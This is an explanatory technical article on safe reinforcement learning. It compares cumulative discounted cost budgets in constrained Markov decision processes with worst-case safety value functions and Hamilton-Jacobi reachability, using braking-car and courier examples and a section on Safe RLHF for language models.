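# Worst-case safety value functions and discounted cumulative cost in reinforcement learning

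## Markov decision processes, safety margins and persistent safety

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to behave safely. For example, a delivery drone should be fast, but it must also stay clear of buildings, and no gain in speed makes up for a collision.

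*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to formulate that second demand. According to *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026), two families dominate among methods that learn by acting in the environment. Methods in the first family assign a cost to each violation and keep the expected total cost under a limit. Methods in the second look for the worst violation the agent will ever commit from its current state and require that this value never rise above zero. Both families use the same few definitions.

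### States, policies and values

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s, a description of the situation complete enough that earlier history adds nothing to predictions of what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The agent picks an action a, such as a braking force, and the environment moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a), a number that measures how well the step served the task.

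A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may fix one action for each state or give probabilities over several. Running a policy from a starting state s₀ produces a trajectory, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, each starting state has exactly one trajectory. This is the simplest setting for discussing safety. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) adopt it in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, calling deterministic dynamics a reasonable assumption in safe control. Chance makes safety much more complicated, because a single state can then lead to many possible futures, some safe and some not.

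To compare policies one needs a single number per starting state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps away the weight γ^t. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a state under a policy:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

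The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, so the sum stays finite even if the trajectory never ends. The related action value Q(s, a) fixes the first action at a and follows the policy afterwards. It is more useful than the state value when an agent has to judge a particular action before taking it.

Nobody computes V by adding up infinitely many terms. A Bellman recursion expresses the value of a state through the value of the next one:

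V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s') ].

The discounted sum of rewards can be written as one step of reward plus a discounted remainder, so an algorithm can improve its estimates from single transitions without waiting for a trajectory to finish.

The same equation can be used as an update rule, where substituting any guess for V on the right gives a new guess on the left. The new guess averages the old one over the possible next states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that averaging never increases the largest error. Multiplying by γ then shrinks that error. An update that shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a fixed factor is called a contraction.

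With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after 44 rounds of the update. The solution is unique, because the update leaves any solution unchanged but would move two different solutions closer together. The starting guess does not matter, as *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out for the version of the update that picks the best action in each state. These properties are a large part of why discounted sums are convenient for learning. The corresponding worst-case recursion takes a maximum instead of a sum, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its undiscounted form is not a contraction.

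### The safety margin and the costs made from it

Reward measures how well the task goes. Measuring safety requires a second function of the state, the safety margin h(s), which is at most zero when the constraint holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. For example, if a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, a natural choice is h = 2 − d, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. Then h = −3 at 5 metres and h = 1.5 at half a metre.

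In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) model a car and an obstacle as rectangles and measure their overlap along four directions, the length and width axes of each rectangle. If the rectangles do not overlap along at least one of these directions, they do not touch. The smallest of the four overlaps can therefore serve as the margin h, which is negative when the car is clear of the obstacle and positive in a collision.

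But a car can miss the obstacle and still spin off the road. So Jiang and colleagues compute another margin for the stability of the chassis, scale both to comparable size and merge them with a smoothed maximum. The merged number is positive whenever the car breaks either limit. (The smoothing lands slightly above the true maximum, so it can also flag a state where both margins are negative but only just.)

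Methods that add up costs need a non-negative penalty c(s) for each step, and there are two usual ways to get one from h:

- The indicator cost is 1 if h(s) > 0 and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues define their cost signal this way.
- The hinge cost is max{h(s), 0}, the positive part of h. Li and colleagues use this one.

The indicator cost, summed over a trajectory, counts the steps in violation, regardless of severity. It assigns 1 to a car one centimetre past a line and 1 to a car five metres past it, whereas the hinge cost assigns 0.01 and 5. Both costs discard the value of h in safe states, so the cost is 0 whether a car has 20 metres to spare or one centimetre.

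*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) defines h as zero in every safe state and positive elsewhere, which makes it in effect a hinge cost. The later survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) does the same. This definition keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states, but the worst value of h along a safe trajectory is always zero, so it doesn't indicate how close the trajectory came to an unsafe state.

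### A warning about signs

Throughout, h(s) ≤ 0 is safe and h(s) > 0 is a violation. Yu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also use this convention. Much of the control literature uses the opposite sign, often still with the letter h. One example is work on control barrier functions, which keep a system safe by limiting how fast a margin may shrink. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines the safe set as the states with h ≥ 0, as does *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (2026).

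A function's name is not a reliable guide to which sign means safe. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns a safety filter for racing cars, uses a "safety margin function" g that is negative when the car has failed. In the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the constraint function is written c, which nearly always stands for cost in reinforcement learning, but c ≥ 0 means safe.

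Replacing h with −h and swapping every maximum with a minimum converts one sign convention to the other. The worst moment of a trajectory is the largest value of h in one convention and the smallest value of −h in the other, so a cautious policy that minimises the first also maximises the second. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper follows is to check whether it gives a crash a positive or negative value.

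### Safe now and safe from now on

The sign of h(s) indicates only whether the constraint holds in the current state. Yu and colleagues give the example of a fast vehicle close behind an obstacle. It has not hit anything, so h is negative, but it cannot brake in time and will crash whatever the driver does. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation. When the violation is a crash, roboticists call this an inevitable collision state.

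A controller therefore cannot stay safe just by checking at each step that the next state has h ≤ 0. It may enter an unrecoverable state that still passes the check, and some steps later have no available action that passes. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes this point about any rule that only keeps the system out of the failure set at each step.

The goal is persistent safety, which means that h(s_t) ≤ 0 now and at every later step t. Unlike the sign of h(s), persistent safety depends on the policy as well as the state. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy satisfies the constraint forever. A more skilful policy may have a larger feasible set. The largest feasible set over all policies contains every state from which at least one policy can satisfy the constraint forever, and control theorists call it the viability kernel.

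*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the states with h ≤ 0 as those that would be safe if the controller had no limits, for example on braking or steering. The viability kernel is the subset of these states that remains safe under the controller's real limits. The other states with h ≤ 0 are unrecoverable.

### The braking car

In an example that later comparisons also use, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a line D metres ahead that it must not cross. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s² but cannot steer, and its motion is deterministic. The safety margin h is the car's position in metres past the line, so h = −D at the start.

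Under constant braking b, a car at speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres. Here that is 400/16 = 25 metres, and at full braking the car covers 20t − 4t² metres in the first t seconds. Suppose D = 20 and the driver brakes as hard as possible from the first instant:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Safety margin h (m) | Indicator cost | Hinge cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16 | −11 | 0 | 0 |
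| 1.0 | 12 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 4 | +4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | +5 | 1 | 5 |

The car crosses the line after about 1.4 seconds, still doing about 9 m/s, and stops 5 metres beyond it. At time zero the constraint held with 20 metres to spare and both costs were zero. But the state was already unrecoverable, because no policy brakes harder than this one, so every policy would have crossed the line.

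With D = 30, the outcome depends on the policy. A driver who brakes at once stops 5 metres short of the line, and h peaks at −5. A driver who waits half a second travels 10 metres at full speed and another 25 while braking, ending 5 metres past the line. The shared starting state, where h = −30, is in the viability kernel and in the prompt driver's feasible set, but not in the slow driver's. With D = 25, the prompt driver stops on the line with h = 0, which counts as safe.

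The boundary of the kernel depends on speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* shows that a robot approaching a wall is safe exactly when its distance is at least v²/(2b), where b is its maximum acceleration. By the same formula, the car needs 6.25 metres at 10 m/s and 56.25 metres at 30 m/s. A margin that measures only position has the same value at 20 metres whatever the speed, although that distance is enough up to about 17.9 m/s and too little at 20 m/s.

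Two numbers describe this car's state, so the kernel can be found by hand. Realistic models have many more. The usual numerical approach divides the state space into a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, this approach has in practice been limited to systems with at most six dimensions. For larger systems, researchers use learning methods, which need a quantity to measure.

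In the table, the hinge costs add up to 10, the indicator costs add up to 3, and the worst value of h is 5. Unlike the worst value, the totals depend on how often and how long the state is recorded. Recording the same drive every quarter of a second raises the hinge total to 17.5 and the indicator total to 5, but the worst value is still 5. If recording continues while the car stands beyond the line, both totals keep growing. However, the totals are lower for a driver who crosses the line and promptly reverses than for one who stays beyond it, an improvement that the worst value does not capture.

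A training method can measure danger by its total over a trajectory or by its worst moment. Yu and colleagues favour the worst moment. A vehicle, for example, has to keep its distance at every instant, not just on average, because a collision may take only a single time step. Li and colleagues add that a limit on the expected total can hold while individual trajectories still violate the constraint. Ganai and colleagues (2023) point out a drawback of using the worst moment. If a policy gets safer in a way that leaves the largest violation unchanged, the worst-case value stays the same at every state before that violation, so the learner gets no credit for the improvement.

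## The discounted cost budget of constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions, each with a limit on its expected total. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. These are objectives for running a queue or a data network, and safety researchers adopted the framework later.

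With one cost function, the problem is to maximise

J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

over all policies π that satisfy

J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d.

The cost may depend on both the state and the action, and d is the budget. The expectation is over the random starting state and any randomness in the policy and the environment.

The cumulative cost value V_c(s) is the same sum from a known starting state s. Like the reward value, it splits into one step of cost and a discounted remainder:

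V_c(s) = E[ c(s, a) + γ V_c(s') ].

The algorithms that learn V from single transitions can therefore learn V_c too.

For the braking car that starts 20 metres from the line, we can compute V_c backwards from the end of the recording, when the car stops, using the indicator cost, half-second steps and γ = 0.99. V_c is 1 at the last step, 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 at the step before, and 2.97 at the first step past the line. The three earlier steps have zero cost, so V_c shrinks by 1% with each step back, to 2.88 at the start. V_c is therefore already positive when the car is still 20 metres from the line and satisfies the constraint.

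### Occupancy measures

A policy affects both totals only through how often, and how soon, it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records this:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The expected total cost is then the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected total reward has the same form. Both are linear in ρ but not in the policy's action probabilities, because an early action changes which states come later, and the probabilities multiply along the trajectory.

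Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The total for each state must equal its share of the starting distribution plus the discounted flow into it from other states:

Σₐ ρ(s', a) = (1 − γ) P(s₀ = s') + γ Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) P(s' | s, a).

These conditions are also linear, so finding the best non-negative ρ within the budget is a linear programme, which standard software solves to a global optimum. Dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state. This method requires a known model and few enough states to list.

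The best policy may have to be random. Suppose a courier robot has two routes. The fast one has an expected total reward of 10 and an expected total cost of 4, and the slow one has a reward of 6 and no cost. The budget is 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 4p, so the best choice is p = 1/4, which gives a reward of 7. If it had to take the same route every time, it would have to take the slow one, for a reward of 6. The random policy's expected cost equals the budget, but on the one trip in four when the robot takes the fast route, the expected cost is four times the budget.

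### Why a penalty can replace the budget

Many learning methods remove the constraint and charge a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost. This price is a Lagrange multiplier, and the new objective is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − d ].

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc.

Let g(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. g(λ) is at least the best reward achievable within the budget, because a policy that meets the budget has J_c − d ≤ 0, so the penalty cannot make its L lower than its reward. The smallest g(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is the tightest of these upper bounds. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the constrained optimum.

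For the courier, g(λ) = max{10 − 4λ, 6} + λ, which is 10 at λ = 0, 8.5 at λ = 0.5, 7 at λ = 1 and 8 at λ = 2. The minimum, 7, equals the best reward within the budget, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to pick one route and keep to it, the best reward within the budget would be 6 and the gap would be 1.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget.

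The proof shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. Blending the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets gives the occupancy measure of some policy, and by linearity its reward and cost are the same blend of the originals. The best reward at any intermediate budget therefore lies on or above the straight line between the best rewards at the two budgets, so the function is concave. Together with Slater's condition, this implies that the duality gap is zero. For the courier, the best reward is 6 + d for budgets d up to 4. The slope of this line is 1, which is also the optimal multiplier λ, since each extra unit of budget adds one unit of reward.

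The theorem covers the set of all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the loss is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where ε/(1 − γ) is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that the usual networks do not meet this condition, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Such a network, used for steering, cannot go left of an obstacle half the time and right of it the other half. The proof also depends on the constraint being a sum. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the largest cost can leave a gap.

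### Training with an adjustable price

Nobody knows the right λ in advance. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into a penalty. If the penalty is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. Lagrangian training finds the price by trial:

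1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train the policy on the reward r − λc.
3. Run the policy and estimate its expected total cost J_c.
4. Replace λ with max{0, λ + η(J_c − d)}, where η is a small step size.
5. Return to step 2.

The multiplier λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. For the courier with η = 0.1, the fast route is best at first and exceeds the budget by 3, so λ climbs through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.2. The slow route is then better. Its cost is 1 below the budget, so λ falls to 1.1, then 1.0, then 0.9 (if the tie at 1.0 goes to the slow route), and the courier switches back to the fast route. From then on, it uses the fast route in one round out of four. The average cost over these rounds is 1, which equals the budget, but neither route has a cost of 1.

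Practical algorithms update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, with the policy learning faster, rather than fully training the policy before each change to the multiplier. Oscillation is still a common complaint. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) list oscillation and constraint violations as practical weaknesses of these methods.

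Early policies can also far exceed the budget, because the penalty weight on cost starts at zero. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every policy close to the budget during training. At each update, their algorithm estimates how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the most rewarding change that it predicts will stay within budget. A limit δ on how far the action probabilities may move keeps the prediction roughly valid.

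They prove that the new policy exceeds the budget by at most √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it equals 1,400ε, so ε = 0.1 allows an overshoot of 140. At this discount, an indicator cost cannot total more than 100. In the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, constrained policy optimization did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods.

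Hazra and colleagues use a fixed penalty weight and change the shape of the penalty. Let x be the predicted cost minus the budget. Above the budget, the penalty is x. Below it, the penalty is α(e^(x/α) − 1), which is negative and so acts as a small bonus. With α = 1, the bonus is 0.39 at half a unit under budget and 0.95 at three units under, and it never exceeds 1. The agent therefore has some incentive to limit its cost before it reaches the budget, but little incentive to go far below it. The drawback is that the bonus can lead the policy to give up reward in order to stay under budget. Hazra and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting error.

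### Three averages

All these methods enforce the same inequality, J_c ≤ d, so even a perfectly trained agent may do anything it permits. J_c averages over the time steps of a trajectory, the random outcomes from a given start, and the starting states. The examples below use a budget of d = 5, the indicator cost and γ = 0.99, so a trajectory that violates the constraint at every step has a discounted cumulative cost of 100.

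Averaging over time lets a policy meet the budget even if it eventually violates the constraint forever. For example, a deterministic policy that keeps the constraint for 299 steps and then violates it at every later step has a discounted cost of 100 × 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95, which is within budget. With the hinge cost, averaging over time also hides how severe each violation is. Apart from discounting, one step 5 metres past the line has the same total cost as ten steps half a metre past it.

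**Random outcomes.** From every starting state, the agent has a 5% chance of failing immediately and staying in violation, and otherwise it stays safe. The expected cost is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is again within budget, even though one run in twenty is unsafe throughout.

The agent starts in one of twenty equally likely states, and everything after that is deterministic. From nineteen of them it is always safe, and from the last it violates the constraint at every step. The expected cost is again 5, but here anyone who knew the starting state could predict the failure with certainty.

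Stricter constraints remove some of these averages. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes limits on the expected cost at each step, the total cost of every run, and the cost at every step of every run. The table applies these limits, and a separate budget for each starting state, to the three examples.

| Constraint | Unsafe from step 299 on | Unsafe in 1 run in 20 | Unsafe from 1 start in 20 |
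|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Expected total at most 5 from each starting state | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| Expected cost at most 0.05 at each step | ruled out | allowed | allowed |
| Total at most 5 with probability 1 | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
| Cost 0 at every step with probability 1 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

A small budget limits the chance of any violation. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 therefore caps that probability at 1%, but a budget of 5 puts no cap on it.

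Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst runs. This average is called the conditional value at risk. In the random-outcomes example, the worst tenth of runs have an average cost of 50, ten times the overall mean.

### What a benchmark limit permits

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost functions. Each episode starts with a new random layout of obstacles and goals, so the average over starting states is an average over layouts. The designer sets the cost limit by hand.

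A cost limit is hard to interpret without knowing whether the costs are discounted. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit is 25. If the limit applies to the plain sum, the agent may be unsafe for 25 steps of every episode, for the whole of one episode in forty, or at every step on one layout in forty. If it applies to the discounted sum with γ = 0.99, the agent may be unsafe at every step from step 138 on, which is 862 of the 1,000 steps in every episode.

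Ray and colleagues also recommend reporting the average cost over all of training, because a policy that ends up within budget may have caused many violations while it was learning.

### When a total is the right measure

A cumulative cost suits harms that add up, where less now makes up for more later. Examples are energy use, wear on a gearbox and a worker's exposure to radiation. Paternain and colleagues list power grids, communication networks and finance among the applications of constrained Markov decision processes.

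Even then, the discounting and averaging in J_c may not fit the problem. A joule drawn late in a mission drains a battery as much as one drawn early, so a plain sum describes the battery better than a discounted one. Averaging over good and bad days is fine for an energy bill, but a radiation limit protects each worker separately, so a low dose for one worker does not offset a high dose for another.

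### Safe RLHF and the average over prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats harmlessness as a constraint on this training. Annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, and label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers use these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost C(x, y) of response y to prompt x is positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is safe, so it works like the safety margin h rather than a non-negative cost.

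Dai and colleagues want C(x, y) ≤ 0 to hold for every prompt x and every response y the model might give. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the expected cost instead and adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same substitution for the same reason.

The cost model scores each complete response once, so there is no sum over time, only an average over prompts (the starting states) and the responses the model might sample for each. Because C can be negative, a very safe answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one response has cost −10 and another has cost 5.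 The average of −2.5 satisfies the constraint even though the second response is harmful.

Their remedy is to average the hinge cost, max{C, 0}. The safe response now contributes 0, so the average becomes 2.5, and it reaches zero only if every response is safe. During training, the algorithm improves only helpfulness for the safe responses in each batch, and for the unsafe ones it also applies a penalty with weight λ.

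No policy can have an average hinge cost below zero, so none can satisfy the constraint with strict inequality, and Slater's condition fails. As a result, this λ never decreases, unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises it in proportion to the average hinge cost of the batch, up to a fixed maximum.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on two small language models. The table gives the average cost, the share of responses the cost model rated safe, and the share GPT-4 rated safe on a different mix of prompts.

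| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | hinge cost | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | hinge cost | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

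The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost well below the limit of zero, yet the cost model rates almost a quarter of its responses unsafe. Training with the hinge cost lowered the share of unsafe responses for both models without reducing average helpfulness, which fell slightly under Safe RLHF. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's ratings are a more independent check. By those ratings, more than a quarter of responses are unsafe even with the hinge cost. The hinge-cost method aims to satisfy a constraint on every prompt, but it applies a penalty with a capped weight, which does not guarantee that the constraint holds.

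Several later methods address other weaknesses of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit on expected harm. This makes a model less likely to pass only because of a lucky sample of prompts, but it can still meet the limit by offsetting harmful answers with safe ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text. The same paper describes RAD, a 2026 method that compares whole distributions of cost instead of their means but still does not constrain each prompt separately.

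## The worst violation along a trajectory as a value function

Under a cost budget, safe steps can make up for unsafe ones. A maximum rules this out, because a single bad step determines it however many good steps surround it. For a deterministic system, Yu and colleagues define the worst-case safety value of a policy π at a state s as

V_h(s) = max{ h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … }, starting from s₀ = s and following π.

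A driver who starts 20 metres from the line at 20 m/s and brakes at once ends 5 metres past it, so V_h = 5 at the start. (If the margin on an endless trajectory climbs towards a limit without reaching it, V_h is that limit.)

The optimal safety value V_h*(s) is the smallest V_h(s) that any policy can achieve from s.

### Why a value of at most zero means persistent safety

V_h(s) is the largest value of h along the policy's trajectory from s, so V_h(s) ≤ 0 exactly when h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t, which is the definition of persistent safety. The policy's feasible set is therefore the zero sublevel set of V_h, the set of states where V_h ≤ 0.

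The viability kernel is likewise the set of states where the optimal value V_h*(s) is at most zero. If V_h*(s) ≤ 0, a policy that attains this minimum satisfies the constraint forever from s. Conversely, if any policy satisfies the constraint forever from s, its value there is at most zero, and so is the minimum over all policies.

This argument assumes that some policy attains the minimum. Suppose the car could brake at any rate below 8 m/s² but not at 8 itself. From 25 metres, it would always cross the line, but the overshoot could be made arbitrarily small. The infimum of the overshoots is zero, so the state would have an optimal value of zero and still lie outside the kernel. If the optimal value is strictly below zero, some policy must have a negative value, so the state is in the kernel even if no policy attains the minimum.

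### The safety recursion

To get a recursion, separate the first margin from the rest:

V_h(s) = max{ h(s₀), max{ h(s₁), h(s₂), … } }.

The policy chooses each action from the current state alone, and the environment is deterministic. Starting the policy afresh at s₁ therefore produces the same states s₁, s₂ and so on, which makes the inner maximum the value of s₁. Writing s' for the next state gives

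V_h(s) = max{ h(s), V_h(s') }.

For the optimal value, the agent also chooses the first action a, which determines s'. Nothing it does can change h(s), so it can only make the second term as small as possible:

V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V_h*(s') }.

An agent that knows V_h* can act well by taking the action with the smallest next value, V_h*(s'). By the recursion, this value is at most V_h*(s), so V_h* never rises along the trajectory. Since the margin h never exceeds V_h* in any state, it never exceeds the value at the start. Checking V_h* one step ahead therefore keeps the agent from entering an unrecoverable state, which checking h alone can fail to do.

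We can also use the recursion to compute V_h*. If we start with h as the first guess and apply the recursion k times, the estimate is the worst margin within the next k steps under the best control. For the car at 20 m/s and 20 metres from the line, with half-second steps, the estimates are −20, −11, −4, +1, +4, and then +5 in every later round. A planner that looked only one second ahead would get −4 and classify this state as safe.

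The starting guess matters because the recursion has more than one solution. Any constant larger than every possible value of h also satisfies it, which is one reason learning methods usually add a discount factor.

### The braking car in closed form

Full braking keeps the car further back at every instant than any other policy would, so it attains the minimum. The car only moves forward, which means that h is largest where the car stops. With speed v, maximum braking b and distance D to the line,

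V_h*(v, D) = v²/(2b) − D.

At 20 m/s with b = 8, this is 25 − D, which is −5 when D is 30 metres and +5 when D is 20 metres. The table compares two choices for the first half-second as a check on the recursion.

| Distance at start (m) | First half-second | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance afterwards (m) | V_h* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | full braking | 16 | 21 | −5 |
| 30 | no braking | 20 | 20 | +5 |
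| 20 | full braking | 16 | 11 | +5 |
| 20 | no braking | 20 | 10 | +15 |

From 30 metres the recursion gives max{−30, −5} = −5, and from 20 metres it gives max{−20, +5} = +5. Both match the formula.

The sign of V_h* determines whether the state is in the kernel, and the magnitude is in the units of h, here metres. At −5, the best driver stops 5 metres short of the line, and at +5 even the best driver overshoots it by 5 metres. The magnitude still matters when no safe action is left. From 20 metres, braking and coasting both lead to a violation, but braking limits it to 5 metres and coasting raises it to 15.

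*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as turning a "game of kind", such as not hitting an obstacle, into a "game of degree", such as staying as far from it as possible.

The value in this example is a distance, not a time. With 5 metres of slack, the driver can delay braking by a quarter of a second at 20 m/s, or by half a second at 10 m/s. The value also doesn't include how fast the car crosses the line, unless h measures speed too.

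### The adversarial version

So far the driver has known exactly how well the brakes work. Robust reachability analysis adds a disturbance w, such as wind or ice, that the controller does not choose and knows only within bounds. It treats the disturbance as an opponent trying to cause a violation.

Suppose ice may reduce the car's braking by up to 3 m/s². The driver starts 30 metres from the line at 20 m/s and brakes as hard as possible:

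| Braking lost to ice (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Largest h along the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | −5 |
| 1.75 | 32 | +2 |
| 3 | 40 | +10 |

Each number in the last column is a maximum over time. The adversarial value also takes the maximum over disturbances, which gives +10. Without ice, the state is safe, and "worst case" means only the worst moment of a single known trajectory. With ice, the state is safe only if the driver can stay safe at every moment under every disturbance within the bounds. The value depends on those bounds, not on how likely ice is. If ice can take away 3 m/s² of braking, the car needs 40 metres to be safe at 20 m/s, up from 25.

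In full, the adversarial value is a maximum over the opponent's strategies, a minimum over the controller's actions and a maximum over time, in the order that the survey by Ganai and colleagues uses. For a single step, it satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of max over w of V(s') }.

The order of the minimum and the inner maximum can matter. Suppose two cyclists ride toward each other on a narrow path and will collide if both swerve to the same side of it. The first wants to avoid a collision and the second wants to cause one. Whichever cyclist can react to the other's swerve always succeeds.

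Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, let the opponent respond to everything the controller has done up to and including the present moment, but not to future actions. They give the opponent this advantage because they would rather overestimate the set of unsafe states than underestimate it. According to the CMU Intent Lab, the advantage is small and enlarges that set only slightly. It disappears when the control and the disturbance affect the motion through separate terms.

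A more serious source of pessimism is that the disturbance can jump to a different value at any time. This assumption suits gusts of wind better than an unknown constant such as a vehicle's mass. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too pessimistic for quantities that stay constant or change slowly.

### From pursuit games to reinforcement learning

Mitchell and colleagues trace their approach to Rufus Isaacs, whose book *Differential Games* (1967) is about pursuit and evasion. Isaacs calculated capture regions, the sets of starting positions from which a pursuer can catch an evader. If the pursuer represents everything that could push a system into failure, the capture region is the set of unsafe states.

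Barron and Ishii published *The Bellman equation for minimizing the maximum cost* in 1989, and Barron published *Differential games with maximum cost* in 1990. *Infinite Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control Problems with Running Maximum Cost* (Kröner, Picarelli and Zidani, 2018) treats random dynamics.

In continuous time, the safety recursion becomes a differential equation. Let V(s, t) be the worst margin between time t and a fixed end time, and let each step last Δ seconds. Subtracting V(s, t) from both sides of the adversarial recursion gives

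0 = max{ h(s) − V(s, t), min over a of max over w of [ V(s', t + Δ) − V(s, t) ] }.

Dividing the second term by Δ does not change whether the maximum is zero. As Δ shrinks, that term becomes the rate at which the value changes along the trajectory, and the result is a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. At every state and time, either the present margin is the worst from now on, or the value stays constant when both players play optimally. The value can have kinks where it has no derivative, for example where the better way round an obstacle switches from left to right. Mathematicians therefore use a generalised solution called the viscosity solution.

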